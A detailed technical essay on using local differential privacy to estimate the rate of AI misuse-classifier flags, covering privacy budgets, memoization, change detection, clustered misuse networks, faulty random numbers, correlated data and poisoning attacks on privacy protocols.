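Kent, Berrett and Yu (2024), in *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, distinguish two privacy guarantees for people who contribute many observations. Event-level privacy limits how much the probability of any series of reports can change when one observation in a person's history changes. User-level privacy applies the same limit when any number of the observations change, even all of them.

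In the running example, one observation is one week's flag. A provider that collects weekly reports with new noise at ε = 1 can truthfully say that each week's flag has event-level privacy at ε = 1, but the guarantee for a person's whole year is much weaker, at ε = 52. If clients instead reported on every request at ε = 1, the yearly ε for a person who made 100 requests a week would be 5,200.

Event-level privacy works well for someone who asks a single compromising question. It does much less for someone who asks about the same illegal drug every week, because each report adds evidence of the same habit. Kent and colleagues note that event-level privacy does not prevent this kind of leakage from repeated measurements.

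### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the provider promises user-level privacy with a budget of B over T weeks. It could split the budget evenly and have every client report every week at ε = B/T. When ε is small, the variance of one week's estimate is about 1/(nε²), or T²/(nB²). Averaging T independent weekly estimates divides the variance by T, so the long-run average has a variance of about T/(nB²).

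The provider could instead have each client report only once, in a randomly chosen week, and use all of B for that report. Only n/T clients then report each week, so one week's variance is about T/(nB²), and the long-run average has a variance of about 1/(nB²). This rotation gives a lower variance because cutting the number of reports by a factor of T multiplies the variance by T, while cutting ε by the same factor multiplies it by T².

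For a budget of 1 per year in the running example, the difference is large:

| | Every client reports weekly | Each client reports once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 10 million | 192,000 |
| ε per report | 0.019 | 1 |
| Standard error, one week (percentage points) | 1.64 | 0.22 |
| Standard error, yearly average (percentage points) | 0.23 | 0.030 |

With rotation, the yearly average is as accurate as an estimate from a single week in which all 10 million clients report at ε = 1. Each client has to choose its week independently of its flags, because otherwise the timing of its report would reveal them.

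A client that reports once could also use the one-bit method to send the share of the 52 weeks in which it had a flag. The accuracy would be exactly the same, because the method's random rounding has the same effect as picking a week at random and reporting its flag.

Kent and colleagues give a method that is more accurate when all clients' observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Half of the clients privately vote on which narrow interval contains the average. Each client in the other half moves its own average into that interval if it falls outside, then adds noise in proportion to the interval's width. Apart from logarithmic factors, the variance falls to about 1/(nTB²), as if there were T times as many clients.

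Misuse flags are unlikely to fit that assumption, because some people misuse a model repeatedly and most never do. If the same 10,000 clients had a flag every week and nobody else ever did, their averages would be 1 and everybody else's would be 0. The vote would pick an interval near 0, the second step would lower the 10,000 clients' averages to the top of that interval, and the estimate would miss most of the misuse.

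They also prove that, for a fixed number of users, giving each user more observations cannot in general reduce the error to zero. They consider users with unlimited data, who all know the true answer exactly. Each user must still hide it with noise, so n reports at ε carry only a limited amount of information, roughly proportional to nε², which is enough to distinguish only a limited number of possible answers.

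This minimum error shrinks exponentially as nε² grows when estimating a single average, but much more slowly when estimating the shape of a whole distribution. With 10 million clients at ε = 0.1, nε² is 100,000, and the minimum for an average is negligible. A provider that wants only the flagged rate loses far more accuracy from differences among its clients than from this minimum.

### Storing the noise

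Memoization is a way to send many reports without spending ε on each. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, built Google's system for Chrome around it. For a yes/no flag, it works like this:

1. The client draws one noisy answer for "flagged" and one for "not flagged", and stores both.
2. Each week it looks up the stored answer for its current flag.
3. It adds some new noise to that answer and sends the result.

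Without the first step, the collector could average the noise away. The paper's example is a survey in which people give their true answer 75% of the time. If one person says "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1 in 10^24. With a stored answer, even unlimited reports can reveal only that answer, which may be false. The new noise in the third step makes it harder to recognize a client by its stored answers, and protects a single report more than the whole series.

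For Chrome home pages, a single report had an ε of 0.53, and the paper's formula gives an ε of 2.04 for any number of reports on an unchanged home page. About 14 million people reported daily, and Google could at best detect a home page shared by 0.1% of them. The flagged rate in the running example is also 0.1%.

These limits assume that the true value stays the same, but a client's flag will usually change over time. If the collector sees a client's stored answer change, it knows that the client's flag changed. Ding and colleagues, who used memoization in Microsoft's Windows telemetry, acknowledge that it violates differential privacy for this reason, however small ε is. They describe the leak as limited because a change in the answer does not show what the value was before or after.

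When flags are rare, the collector can usually work that out. Suppose clients send their stored answers without further noise, and one client sends "no" in 51 weeks and "yes" in one. Almost nobody has a flag in most weeks, so the week with the different answer must be the flagged one. The same holds for a client that sends "yes" in 51 weeks and "no" in one, even though both of its stored answers are false.

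Only clients whose two stored answers are identical avoid being identified. At ε = 1, the answers differ for 61% of clients. If a different 10,000 clients had a flag each week, 520,000 clients would have one over a year, and the collector could identify about 315,000 of them and the week each had the flag. Lowering ε barely helps, since the two answers differ for at least half of all clients at any ε.

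The noise added in RAPPOR's third step reduces this leak. Microsoft's version reverses the stored answer 20% of the time. If an observer has worked out a client's usual answer, one week's report can then raise their estimate of the odds of a flag that week by a factor of at most 4. The observer could still detect a flag that lasts for many reports. In the running example at ε = 1, this noise would also raise the standard error from 0.030 to 0.055 percentage points.

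Microsoft used the method with ε = 1 to collect, every six hours, the number of seconds people spent in an app. The 20% reversal lowers ε for a single report to about 0.57 by the paper's formula, although the paper gives 0.686. Seconds of use change constantly, and each new value would need a new stored answer. Each device therefore uses its own random offset to round its value up or down to one of a few fixed points. Small changes then usually leave the stored answer unchanged, and the rounding errors cancel out across devices.

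The resulting guarantee hides a person only among others with the same pattern of changes. Ding and colleagues checked 31 days of data on 3 million users. More than 2 million had the simplest pattern, a single rounded value throughout, but between 1% and 5% shared their pattern with at most one other person. Joseph, Ullman and colleagues object in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (2018) that such a guarantee depends on how other people behave and may not protect people with unusual habits. People who trigger a misuse classifier repeatedly would often be in that group.

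Memoization can also remove the accuracy gained by averaging over many weeks. If clients add new noise every week at ε = 1 and the rate is steady, the average over a year has a standard error of 0.004 percentage points. If they reuse their noise and their flags don't change, every week has the same error, so the yearly average has a standard error of 0.030 points, the same as a single week. A provider could see 52 nearly identical estimates of 0.13% and conclude that the rate was well established, when the true rate was 0.1%.

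### Apple's daily budget

Apple chose event-level privacy for the system described in *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, where typing an emoji, for example, counts as one event. The device immediately adds noise to the event's record, stores it, and later sends a random sample of its records, up to a daily limit for each use case. Reports carry no device identifier. Apple's server discards the network address and any association between records, and Apple says it then cannot tell whether two emoji records came from the same person.

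The paper does not add up the ε of one person's records. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, did so by taking apart the software and its configuration files. They found an ε of 1 or 2 per record and these daily allowances:

| Use | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
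| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links feature did not appear to work on the Mac yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On the iPhone software they examined, it was 14 a day. Unused allowance carried over to later days, and they found no lifetime limit. At 6 a day, the total could reach 2,190 in a year.

Apple also changed these settings without announcing it to users. Tang and colleagues found that emoji records had an ε of 2 in a test version of iOS 11, with up to 10 records per report for each language. The sample emoji record in Apple's paper has an ε of 4.

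The yearly total matters only if someone can link one person's records. If Apple discards the links as it describes, an employee who later searches the database finds only separate records, each with its own noise. This anonymity can also strengthen the formal guarantee, an effect researchers call amplification by shuffling. But users then have to trust the collector to discard the links, and local differential privacy is meant to make such trust unnecessary. An AI provider that advertised ε = 1 per week would face the same criticism unless it also published a yearly total.

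In Apple's system, a device creates an emoji record only when somebody types an emoji, so the existence of a record shows that the person used the feature. Similarly, a client that sent a report only after a misuse flag would reveal the flag no matter how much noise the report contained. In the running example, every client therefore reports on schedule whether or not it has a flag.

### A sudden jump

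So far the flagged rate has been steady at 0.1%. Suppose somebody publishes a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards, the prompt spreads, and the rate jumps to 0.3%. The number of flagged clients then rises from 10,000 to 30,000.

At ε = 1, the extra 20,000 clients raise the expected number of yeses by about 9,200, while chance typically moves the count by about 1,400, so the estimated rate rises by 6.6 standard errors. If the provider raises an alarm whenever the estimate is three standard errors above the old rate, it will almost certainly notice the increase within a week. That threshold would cause a false alarm in about one week in 740.

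At ε = 0.1, the jump is only 0.6 standard errors. Averaging T weeks divides the standard error by √T, so the jump reaches three standard errors when

T = (3 × 0.316/0.2)² ≈ 22 weeks.

By then each client has used about 2.2 units of ε. The estimate of 22 weeks is optimistic, because at that point the average is as likely to be below the threshold as above it. The provider needs about 46 weeks to have a 90% chance of an alarm. The calculation also assumes that the provider knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from equally noisy reports, it needs about 45 weeks before the jump and another 45 after it for the difference to reach three standard errors.

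The provider could estimate the rate much more accurately with the same 2.2 units by rotating its clients. If a different 1/22 of the clients reports each week at ε = 2.2, no client reports more than once in the 22 weeks. The weekly standard error is then 0.056 percentage points, and the jump is 3.6 standard errors in the first week. With the stricter budget of 1 per year, rotation would take about 11 weeks to reach three standard errors, while splitting that budget evenly over weekly reports would take more than 11 years.

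With memoization, the collector would detect the jump quickly even at ε = 0.1. Clients whose flags don't change send the same stored answers as the week before, so their noise cancels when the collector subtracts one week's estimate from the next. If 20,000 clients become flagged and nothing else changes, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the jump. This precision comes from visible changes in individual clients' answers, which also expose the flagged clients.

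### Pooling weeks

A provider that keeps all clients reporting at ε = 0.1 might plot a moving average. Averaging over more weeks reduces the noise, but the average takes longer to reach the new rate because weeks from before the jump stay in it longer. After j weeks, an average over W weeks has moved only j/W of the way to the new rate.

| Weeks in the average | Standard error (percentage points) | Full jump, in standard errors | Weeks until the expected average is 3 standard errors above 0.1% |
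|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.6 | Never |
| 4 | 0.158 | 1.3 | Never |
| 13 | 0.088 | 2.3 | Never |
| 23 | 0.066 | 3.0 | 23 |
| 52 | 0.044 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 104 | 0.031 | 6.5 | 49 |

The best number of weeks to average over depends on the size of the jump, which the provider doesn't know beforehand. A 23-week average is the quickest way to find a jump to 0.3%, but it would usually miss a jump to 0.2%. To find the smaller jump, the provider would need to average over about 90 weeks.

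Short waves of misuse are even harder to detect and could leave no clear trace in the reports. If the provider fixes the safeguard after six weeks and the rate returns to 0.1%, an average over exactly those six weeks would be only 1.5 standard errors above normal. A yearly average would rise by about half a standard error.

Pooling works better if the client does it before adding noise. Instead of sending five weekly reports, each client could send one report on whether it had any flag in the last five weeks. If the flags fall on different clients each week, the five-week rate is about 0.5% before the jump and 1.5% after it. The noise is the same as for a weekly report, so the one-point difference is about three standard errors at ε = 0.1. Each client's total ε is then 0.1 instead of 2.2.

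This advantage disappears if the same clients have a flag every week, because the five-week rate is then no higher than the one-week rate. False flags also accumulate over a longer period, so the provider would have to measure the classifier's false-positive rate again for five-week reports.

### Protocols for data that change

Researchers have designed protocols that keep estimates current within a fixed user-level privacy budget. All of them save budget by assuming that something rarely changes, though the assumption differs between protocols.

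Joseph and colleagues assume that the underlying rates rarely change. In their protocol, THRESH, clients belong to unknown groups, and every observation is a random draw at the rate of the client's group. The provider publishes an estimate. After each period, every client compares its recent average with its average at the last update and sends a noisy vote on whether to update the estimate. Clients that have seen a larger change vote for an update more often. If enough clients vote for an update, the provider runs a new round of randomized response. A cap on each client's truthful votes and reports keeps the total privacy loss within the privacy budget, even if the assumptions about the data are false.

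The protocol's accuracy does depend on those assumptions, and rare misuse does not meet them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each client needs about 1/α² observations per period to achieve an error of α. To estimate the flagged rate to within 0.1 percentage points, each client would need about a million observations per period. The groups also have to be large enough for their votes to stand out from the noise. With two groups, 52 periods, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's condition requires at least about 78,000 clients in the smaller group. The running example has only 30,000 flagged clients even after the jump.

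Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues make no assumption about where the data come from. They require only that each client's yes/no value changes at most k times over the whole collection. A flag that appears for one week and then disappears uses two changes. For a collection lasting 64 weeks, the protocol works as follows:

1. The client randomly picks one of its k possible changes and ignores the others.
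2. It randomly picks an interval length of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 weeks.
3. At the end of each interval of that length, it sends a noisy report on whether the chosen change fell in it and in which direction.
4. The collector adds up the reports for intervals that together cover all weeks so far. For week 13, it uses one interval of 8 weeks, one of 4 and one of 1.
5. It scales up the total to allow for the changes and interval lengths that clients left out.

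A client's chosen change affects only one of its reports, so the client does not have to divide its budget among all of them. The error grows in proportion to k, but only with the square of the logarithm of the number of weeks. If a client's flag changes more than k times, the software can ignore the extra changes, with some loss of accuracy.

This is a good result for very long collections, but the constants are large. With ε = 1, k = 2 and 64 weeks, the protocol's estimator has a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points in the running example. If each client instead reports only once, in a random week, the error is 0.24 points. This rotation remains more accurate until the collection has several thousand periods, or roughly a year of hourly reports.

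Ohrimenko, Wirth and Wu (2021), in *Randomize the Future*, also assume at most k changes, but their method's error grows with √k instead of k. If a client split its budget evenly over k changes, each report would be more likely to be true than false by a margin of only about ε/k. Their method correlates the noise across the changes, which raises this margin to the order of ε/√k. The client prepares the noise in advance, so it can report each week without knowing its future flags. The proof requires ε to be at most 1.

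Their error is within a logarithmic factor of a known lower bound. When a client's flag can change almost every week, that bound grows with the number of weeks in the same way as the error under rotation, so rotation is close to the best possible for such clients, apart from constant factors.

With memoization, each new category that a client reports can add to its total privacy loss, so the loss for ten categories could be up to ten times the loss for one. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) reduces this loss by having each client hash the categories into a few groups and store one noisy answer per group. With two groups, the loss for ten categories would be at most twice that of one stored answer. Hashing doesn't reduce the loss for a yes/no flag, which already has only two values.

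More recent work limits a person's total privacy loss within a sliding window of time instead of over a lifetime. In *PLDP-IDS* (2026), each user chooses a window length and a budget that covers everything they report within any window of that length. With a budget of 1 for any 52 weeks, the lifetime total can still grow by 1 each year, so a habit that lasts ten years has much weaker protection than one that lasts a few months.

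Rotation fits this guarantee if each client reports in the same week every year. A client that drew a new week each January might report in late December and again a few days later, using a privacy budget of 2 within a single window. As with any scheme that lets people choose their own ε, the estimate would also depend mostly on those who accept large budgets, so a new kind of misuse might spread among the others for months before it appeared in the estimate.

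## When reports are not independent

Every standard error so far depends on three independence assumptions: different users' true flags are unrelated, each client draws its own noise, and each person uses only one client. Organized misuse violates the first and third, and a programming mistake can violate the second.

### Misuse comes in clusters

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that each ran hundreds or thousands of accounts. The Chinese AI company Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days to collect Claude's reasoning as training data for its own models. Xiaomi's campaign used more than 1,500 accounts and Alibaba's more than 3,500. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts.

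Accounts in such a network tend to get the same result from a classifier because they send similar text. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. A classifier that recognized the prompt would flag nearly all of the accounts, and one that didn't might flag hardly any.

A single customer's app can link thousands of people in the same way. A studio in China used Claude to run the personas in more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. The studio's standing instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. If each victim's phone were a client, a classifier update that recognized those instructions could turn 25,000 flags from no to yes at once, two and a half times as many as the running example has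 in total.

OpenAI also counts its cases by network. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia, and another group linked to the Russian content farm Rybar. In an influence operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), several accounts asked ChatGPT for the same kinds of help, such as polishing work reports. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so they are evidence of how large a cluster can get but not of how much everyday misuse is clustered.

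### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect. Suppose the n clients fall into groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the flags of two clients in the same group, which is 0 if the flags are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Each flag has variance p(1 − p). A group's total contains m of these variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), so its variance is

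m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the sampling variance of the rate:

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] × p(1 − p)/n.

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.3, it is 15.7. For a rare flag, the design effect is roughly the average number of flagged clients in a flagged client's group, counting that client. In the running example, chance would typically move the number of flagged clients by about 400 from week to week, instead of 100.

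Clustering leaves the privacy noise unchanged as long as each client still draws its own. The total variance is therefore

Var(p̂) = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × p(1 − p)/n + e^ε/[(e^ε − 1)²n].

| ε | Sampling variance ÷ noise variance, unrelated flags | Same, with a design effect of 15.7 | Resulting increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | None to speak of |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 1% |
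| 2 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 32% |
| 8 | 3 | 47 | 246% |

Ignoring clustering therefore matters least when privacy is strongest. At ε = 1, the sampling variance, even after clustering enlarges it, is under 2% of the noise variance. At ε = 8, it is about 47 times the noise variance, and a provider that ignored clustering when setting the three-standard-error alarm described earlier would get a false alarm about once every five weeks instead of once every 740 weeks.

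The provider could look for clustering by checking whether its weekly estimates vary more than the formula for unrelated flags predicts. At ε = 8, their variance would be 12 times too large, and the provider would soon notice. At ε = 1, it would be only 1.6% too large, and even after 150 years of weekly estimates that excess would be no bigger than its standard error.

But groups of 50 are much smaller than the networks that Anthropic found. In an extreme case, all clients would belong to networks of 5,380, and each week either every client in a network would be flagged or none would. The sampling variance would then be nearly six times the noise variance at ε = 1, but only about 5% of it at ε = 0.1. The number of flagged clients would always be a multiple of 5,380, and would be zero in about one week out of six, so the usual confidence interval, which assumes a normal distribution, would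 be badly wrong.

If every client reports and the provider only wants this week's count, there is no sampling variance for the design effect to enlarge. If only some clients report, choosing them individually at random also avoids the design effect for that week's count, but enrolling whole companies does not.

### Faulty random numbers

Correlated noise increases the standard error much more than correlated flags do, because noise accounts for nearly all of the variance at ε = 1. If the noise had a correlation of 0.3 within groups of 50, the factor of 15.7 would apply to the noise variance instead of the flag variance. The standard error would rise from 0.030 to 0.12 percentage points, which is more than the flagged rate.

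This can happen because computers usually take random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that calculates a sequence from a starting value called a seed. Two clients with the same seed get the same sequence. Suppose a developer ships one seed in every copy of an app. At ε = 1, all 10 million clients would keep their true flags in some weeks and reverse them in others, and the collector would calculate a flagged rate of −58% or 158%. Each report on its own would still satisfy the ε-LDP inequality. But the 10,000 flagged clients would all send a different report from everyone else, so the collector could identify them all.

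Other faults destroy privacy without affecting the estimate, so the weekly totals look normal. Suppose each client has its own seed, but a faulty generator allows only 30,000 possible seeds. An observer can calculate the noise each seed would produce and compare it with a year of one client's reports. For a client with few flags, only the correct seed would match in nearly every week, and the weeks that didn't match would be the flagged ones.

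A small bias in the random numbers shifts the collector's estimate, and collecting more reports does not remove the shift. At ε = 1, a client should keep its true flag with probability 73.106%. If the client uses one random byte to decide, the probability must be a multiple of 1/256, and the nearest is 187/256, or 73.047%. This changes ε by only 0.003, but if the true rate is 0.1%, the collector's estimate would average 0.23%. The collector can correct this by using 187/256 in its formula, but only if it knows that clients use that probability. At ε = 0.1, the same error in the probability would shift the estimate about nine times as far, because the collector divides by a smaller number.

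Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, tested how bad random numbers affect central differential privacy. They damaged a stream of high-quality random bits and used it to add noise to a count of about 10,000 records at ε = 0.1, repeating this a million times for each type of damage. The results deviated detectably from theory once the researchers had altered about one bit in every 8 to 16. They point out that a detectable deviation does not necessarily break the privacy guarantee. In the byte example, an error too small to matter for privacy can still more than double the estimate of a rare flag, which is another reason to assess privacy separately from deviations in the output.

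To avoid such faults, *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends random number generators secure enough for cryptography. It warns against the Mersenne Twister, the default in many statistical libraries, and against writing seeds into the code or saving them. Generators that run in parallel need different seeds. Existing privacy software doesn't always meet this standard. For *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024), the developers had to replace an insecure generator in the code they were adapting.

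Even a secure pseudorandom generator weakens the guarantee slightly in theory. Differential privacy is supposed to hold against an observer with unlimited computing power, but such an observer could work out the seed. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020) raised this problem for the 2020 US census in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* and noted that the true privacy loss may be larger than stated. Researchers have adapted the definition to cover only observers with realistic computing power, and this weaker version is enough for a provider's purposes.

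### One person, several clients

Privacy loss adds up across one person's clients just as it does across weeks, so someone whose k clients all have the same flag may have a total loss of kε in a single week. At ε = 1, someone who uses a phone, a laptop, a tablet and a work computer could have a total loss of 4, which lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of 55 instead of 2.7.

If the collector knows which accounts belong to the same large network, and either all or none of them have a flag, the privacy loss can leave those accounts with no privacy.

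| Accounts | ε | Expected yeses if all are flagged | Expected yeses if none are | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 1 | 200 | 73 | 7 |
| 273 | 0.1 | 143 | 130 | 8 |
| 3,500 | 0.1 | 1,837 | 1,663 | 30 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise still partly hides the smaller network, but the larger one is plainly exposed. A provider might welcome this if the accounts belonged to criminals, but a legitimate company would be just as exposed if its 3,500 employees all used an internal tool with the same prompt template.

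The provider can limit the loss by having each signed-in person send one report for all their devices. This won't work for fraudulent accounts, because their owners hide that the accounts are connected and may also send false reports.

Several people can also share one client. Anthropic found an account that a reseller used to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The limit of ε still covers each person, because none of them can change more than the client's one report. But the provider would count them all as one client.

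### What other people's reports reveal

One person's reports can reveal another person's flag even if the two don't share an account. Suppose a company's 50 employees use a tool that adds the same template to every request, so that their flags always agree, and one employee switches off reporting. At ε = 1, the other 49 clients would send about 36 yeses if the template triggers the classifier and about 13 if it doesn't, with either count typically varying by about 3 by chance. An observer who knows about the template could almost certainly tell whether the employee who sent nothing had a flag.

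Researchers have argued since 2011 about whether such an inference is a failure of differential privacy. That year, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published an example in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) retells it. The number of cancer patients in a medical database is 10,000 times the value in Bob's record. Someone publishes this number with noise that satisfies central differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The noise is typically about 14 patients, so anyone can divide the result by 10,000, round it and learn Bob's value. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that a good definition of privacy should hide all evidence that a person took part, and that a single record contains all of that evidence only when the records are independent.

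Defenders reply that this was never part of differential privacy's guarantee. Cynthia Dwork, who introduced the term, wrote in 2006 that harmful disclosures could still happen, but that a person's own data would not be the cause. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, made the claim precise by comparing an observer's conclusions when a person's data are used with the same observer's conclusions when a default value replaces them. When ε is small, the two sets of conclusions are nearly the same, whatever the observer believed beforehand and however the data are correlated.

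If a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer may raise Alice's premium because she smokes, whether or not she took part in the study. A definition of privacy that ruled this out would also rule out the study. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no method can both release useful information and guarantee that observers with arbitrary background knowledge learn nothing new about anyone.

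*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the dispute to the difference between correlation and causation. In its example, a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's answer changes one record, so ε limits the effect on the result. Changing Ada's genes could change Byron's too, and the effect could then reach 2ε. Likewise, at the company with the template, changing one employee's flag affects one report, so the limit is ε, while changing the template affects all 50 reports and raises the limit to 50ε.

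In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal wrote that differential privacy's guarantee implicitly assumes independent records. They had used friendships on the social network Gowalla to infer people's locations from differentially private results. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments that the guarantee holds whether or not records are independent. He wrote that it conceals the data that come *from* a person, but not everything that other data reveal *about* that person. Mittal agreed that the distinction was useful, but answered that engineers often apply differential privacy without checking which of the two they need to protect, so users may not get the privacy they expect.

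By then people mostly disagreed about what "privacy" should cover. The mathematics of the leak is less controversial. Saeidian and colleagues proved that, for any ε, a differentially private count can reveal almost as much about one person's entry as publishing the entry would. Their proof uses a database in which everyone else's entry is likely to match that person's, and it concerns the most revealing possible result, which may be rare. If the entries are independent, ε limits how much any result can reveal about one of them.

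A provider can't assume that weakly correlated flags leak little information. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) found that a small change in the correlation, or in ε, can sometimes have an enormous effect on what an observer can infer.

The problem also arises when a single client's report contains several related answers, such as separate flags for fraud and malware. Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Correlation*, measured this kind of leakage for five LDP methods on four real datasets. They concluded that many current assumptions and measures do not describe it accurately.

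The defenders' guarantee covers what matters to one person deciding whether to leave reporting on, because switching it off would not stop other people's reports from revealing whether that person had a flag. A company deciding for its whole staff has to consider the combined privacy loss from all their reports. A provider that uses a small ε can truthfully tell users that their own report reveals very little about them, but it can't promise that nobody will find out whether they had a flag.

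## False, missing and selective reports

All the estimates so far assume that clients follow the procedure. A client that always sends the same answer can distort the estimated rate by more than its share of the population, and the distortion grows as ε shrinks. A client that sends nothing has a smaller effect, but the collector cannot measure that effect from the reports it receives.

### What one report is worth

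The collector's formula for recovering the rate is equivalent to giving each report a value and averaging the values:

value of a "yes" = e^ε/(e^ε − 1)

value of a "no" = −1/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, a "yes" counts as 1.58 and a "no" as −0.58. An honest unflagged client sends "no" about 73% of the time and "yes" about 27%, so its values average zero over many weeks, while an honest flagged client's values average one. An unflagged client that always sends "no" contributes −0.58 every week, which cancels more than half of an honest flagged client's average contribution.

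Suppose 10,000 unflagged clients in the running example, or 0.1% of the total, always send "no". On average, the estimate then falls from 0.1% to 0.042% at ε = 1, and to −0.85% at ε = 0.1.

| ε | Value of a "yes" | Value of a "no" | Change if 10,000 unflagged clients always send "no" (percentage points) | Change if they always send "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | −0.02 | −0.002 | +0.10 |
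| 2 | 1.16 | −0.16 | −0.016 | +0.12 |
| 1 | 1.58 | −0.58 | −0.058 | +0.16 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | −9.5 | −0.95 | +1.05 |

Clients that falsify only the flag and then add noise correctly have less influence. Their values still average either zero or one, so 10,000 of them can move the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, whatever the value of ε.

When the flag is rare, that is enough to hide it completely. If all 10,000 flagged clients randomized a false "not flagged", the estimate would average zero, and their reports would look exactly like those of unflagged clients. If they skipped the randomization and always sent "no", the estimate would average −0.058% at ε = 1 and −0.95% at ε = 0.1, and the provider might notice something was wrong. The magnification therefore helps people who want to distort the figure, such as a competitor who wants a provider's misuse rate to look high, but not misusers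 who only want to disappear from the statistics.

### Why no other protocol avoids this

The magnification follows from the privacy guarantee. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain that LDP makes each message almost independent of the client's data. Because large changes in the data cause only small changes in the messages, the collector's estimate has to be very sensitive to the messages. Anyone who can change the messages directly, even slightly, can therefore change the estimate a lot.

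For n clients of which m are dishonest, they show that the error of randomized response is on the order of

1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The first term is the privacy noise and the second is the manipulation. If the same m clients could lie only about their flags, the second term would be m/n. Because both terms contain 1/ε, the manipulation at small ε exceeds the noise once m is greater than roughly √n, however strict the privacy. For 10 million clients, √n is about 3,200, which is smaller than the network of 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used to reach Claude. Recruiting more clients reduces the noise, but it doesn't reduce the manipulation if the dishonest share stays the same.

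Cheu and colleagues then prove that no other protocol does better by more than a constant factor, as long as each client sends one message without exchange with the collector. Every ε-LDP method for a yes/no value is randomized response followed by further scrambling, so an attack on randomized response works against all of them. In their attack, a random set of m clients always sends "yes". The reports then closely resemble those of an honest population with a higher true rate, so no analysis can reliably tell the two cases apart.

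The theorem guarantees only that an error of this size occurs with a probability of at least 1 in 78, and its proof starts from a true rate of one half. At low rates, false reports can be almost impossible to tell apart from real flags. In the running example at ε = 1, a population with 10,000 honest flagged clients produces 2,694,035 yeses on average. A population with no flagged clients, but with 6,321 that always send "yes", produces the same average with almost the same spread. At ε = 0.1, about 950 such clients would be enough to imitate the 10,000 flagged ones.

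They also define a breakdown point, the share of dishonest clients beyond which a protocol can no longer guarantee any useful accuracy. For a yes/no value it is on the order of ε. This applies when the rate being estimated could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and a much smaller share of dishonest clients is enough to ruin an estimate of a rare flag. At ε = 0.1, the average estimate would fall to zero if roughly 1,050 unflagged clients, about one in 9,500, always sent "no".

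When flags are broken down into d types, dishonest clients can distort the whole set of estimates by about √d times as much, and some popular protocols allow another factor of √d. Protocols that are equally accurate when every client is honest can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist dishonest clients.

### Measured effects

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studies an attacker who adds fake users to a system to raise the estimated share of chosen categories. Fake users can be cheap. The paper cites earlier research that found phone-verified Google accounts on sale for 3 to 50 cents each.

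They derived how far the estimate rises when every fake user sends the most effective report. If fake users make up a share β of all users, the formula for a yes/no flag becomes

rise = β(1 − p) + β/(e^ε − 1).

The first term is how much the fake users could raise the estimate by lying about their flags but adding noise correctly. The second is the magnification. With p = 0.1% and 5% fake users, the estimate rises by 7.9 percentage points at ε = 1, of which 2.9 come from magnification, and by 52.5 points at ε = 0.1, of which 47.5 do. Cao and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between security and privacy.

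One of their experiments used census records of 389,894 people in 102 cities, with ε = 1. Fake users made up 5% of the total and promoted 10 of the cities. Under the many-category version of randomized response, the combined estimated share of those 10 cities rose by 272 percentage points, to an impossible total of more than 100%. Under two methods designed for long lists of categories, it rose by 158 and 118 points. Randomized response is weakest when the list is long. By their formulas, with fewer than five categories and ε = 1, an attacker promoting one category gains no more from randomized response than from the other two methods.

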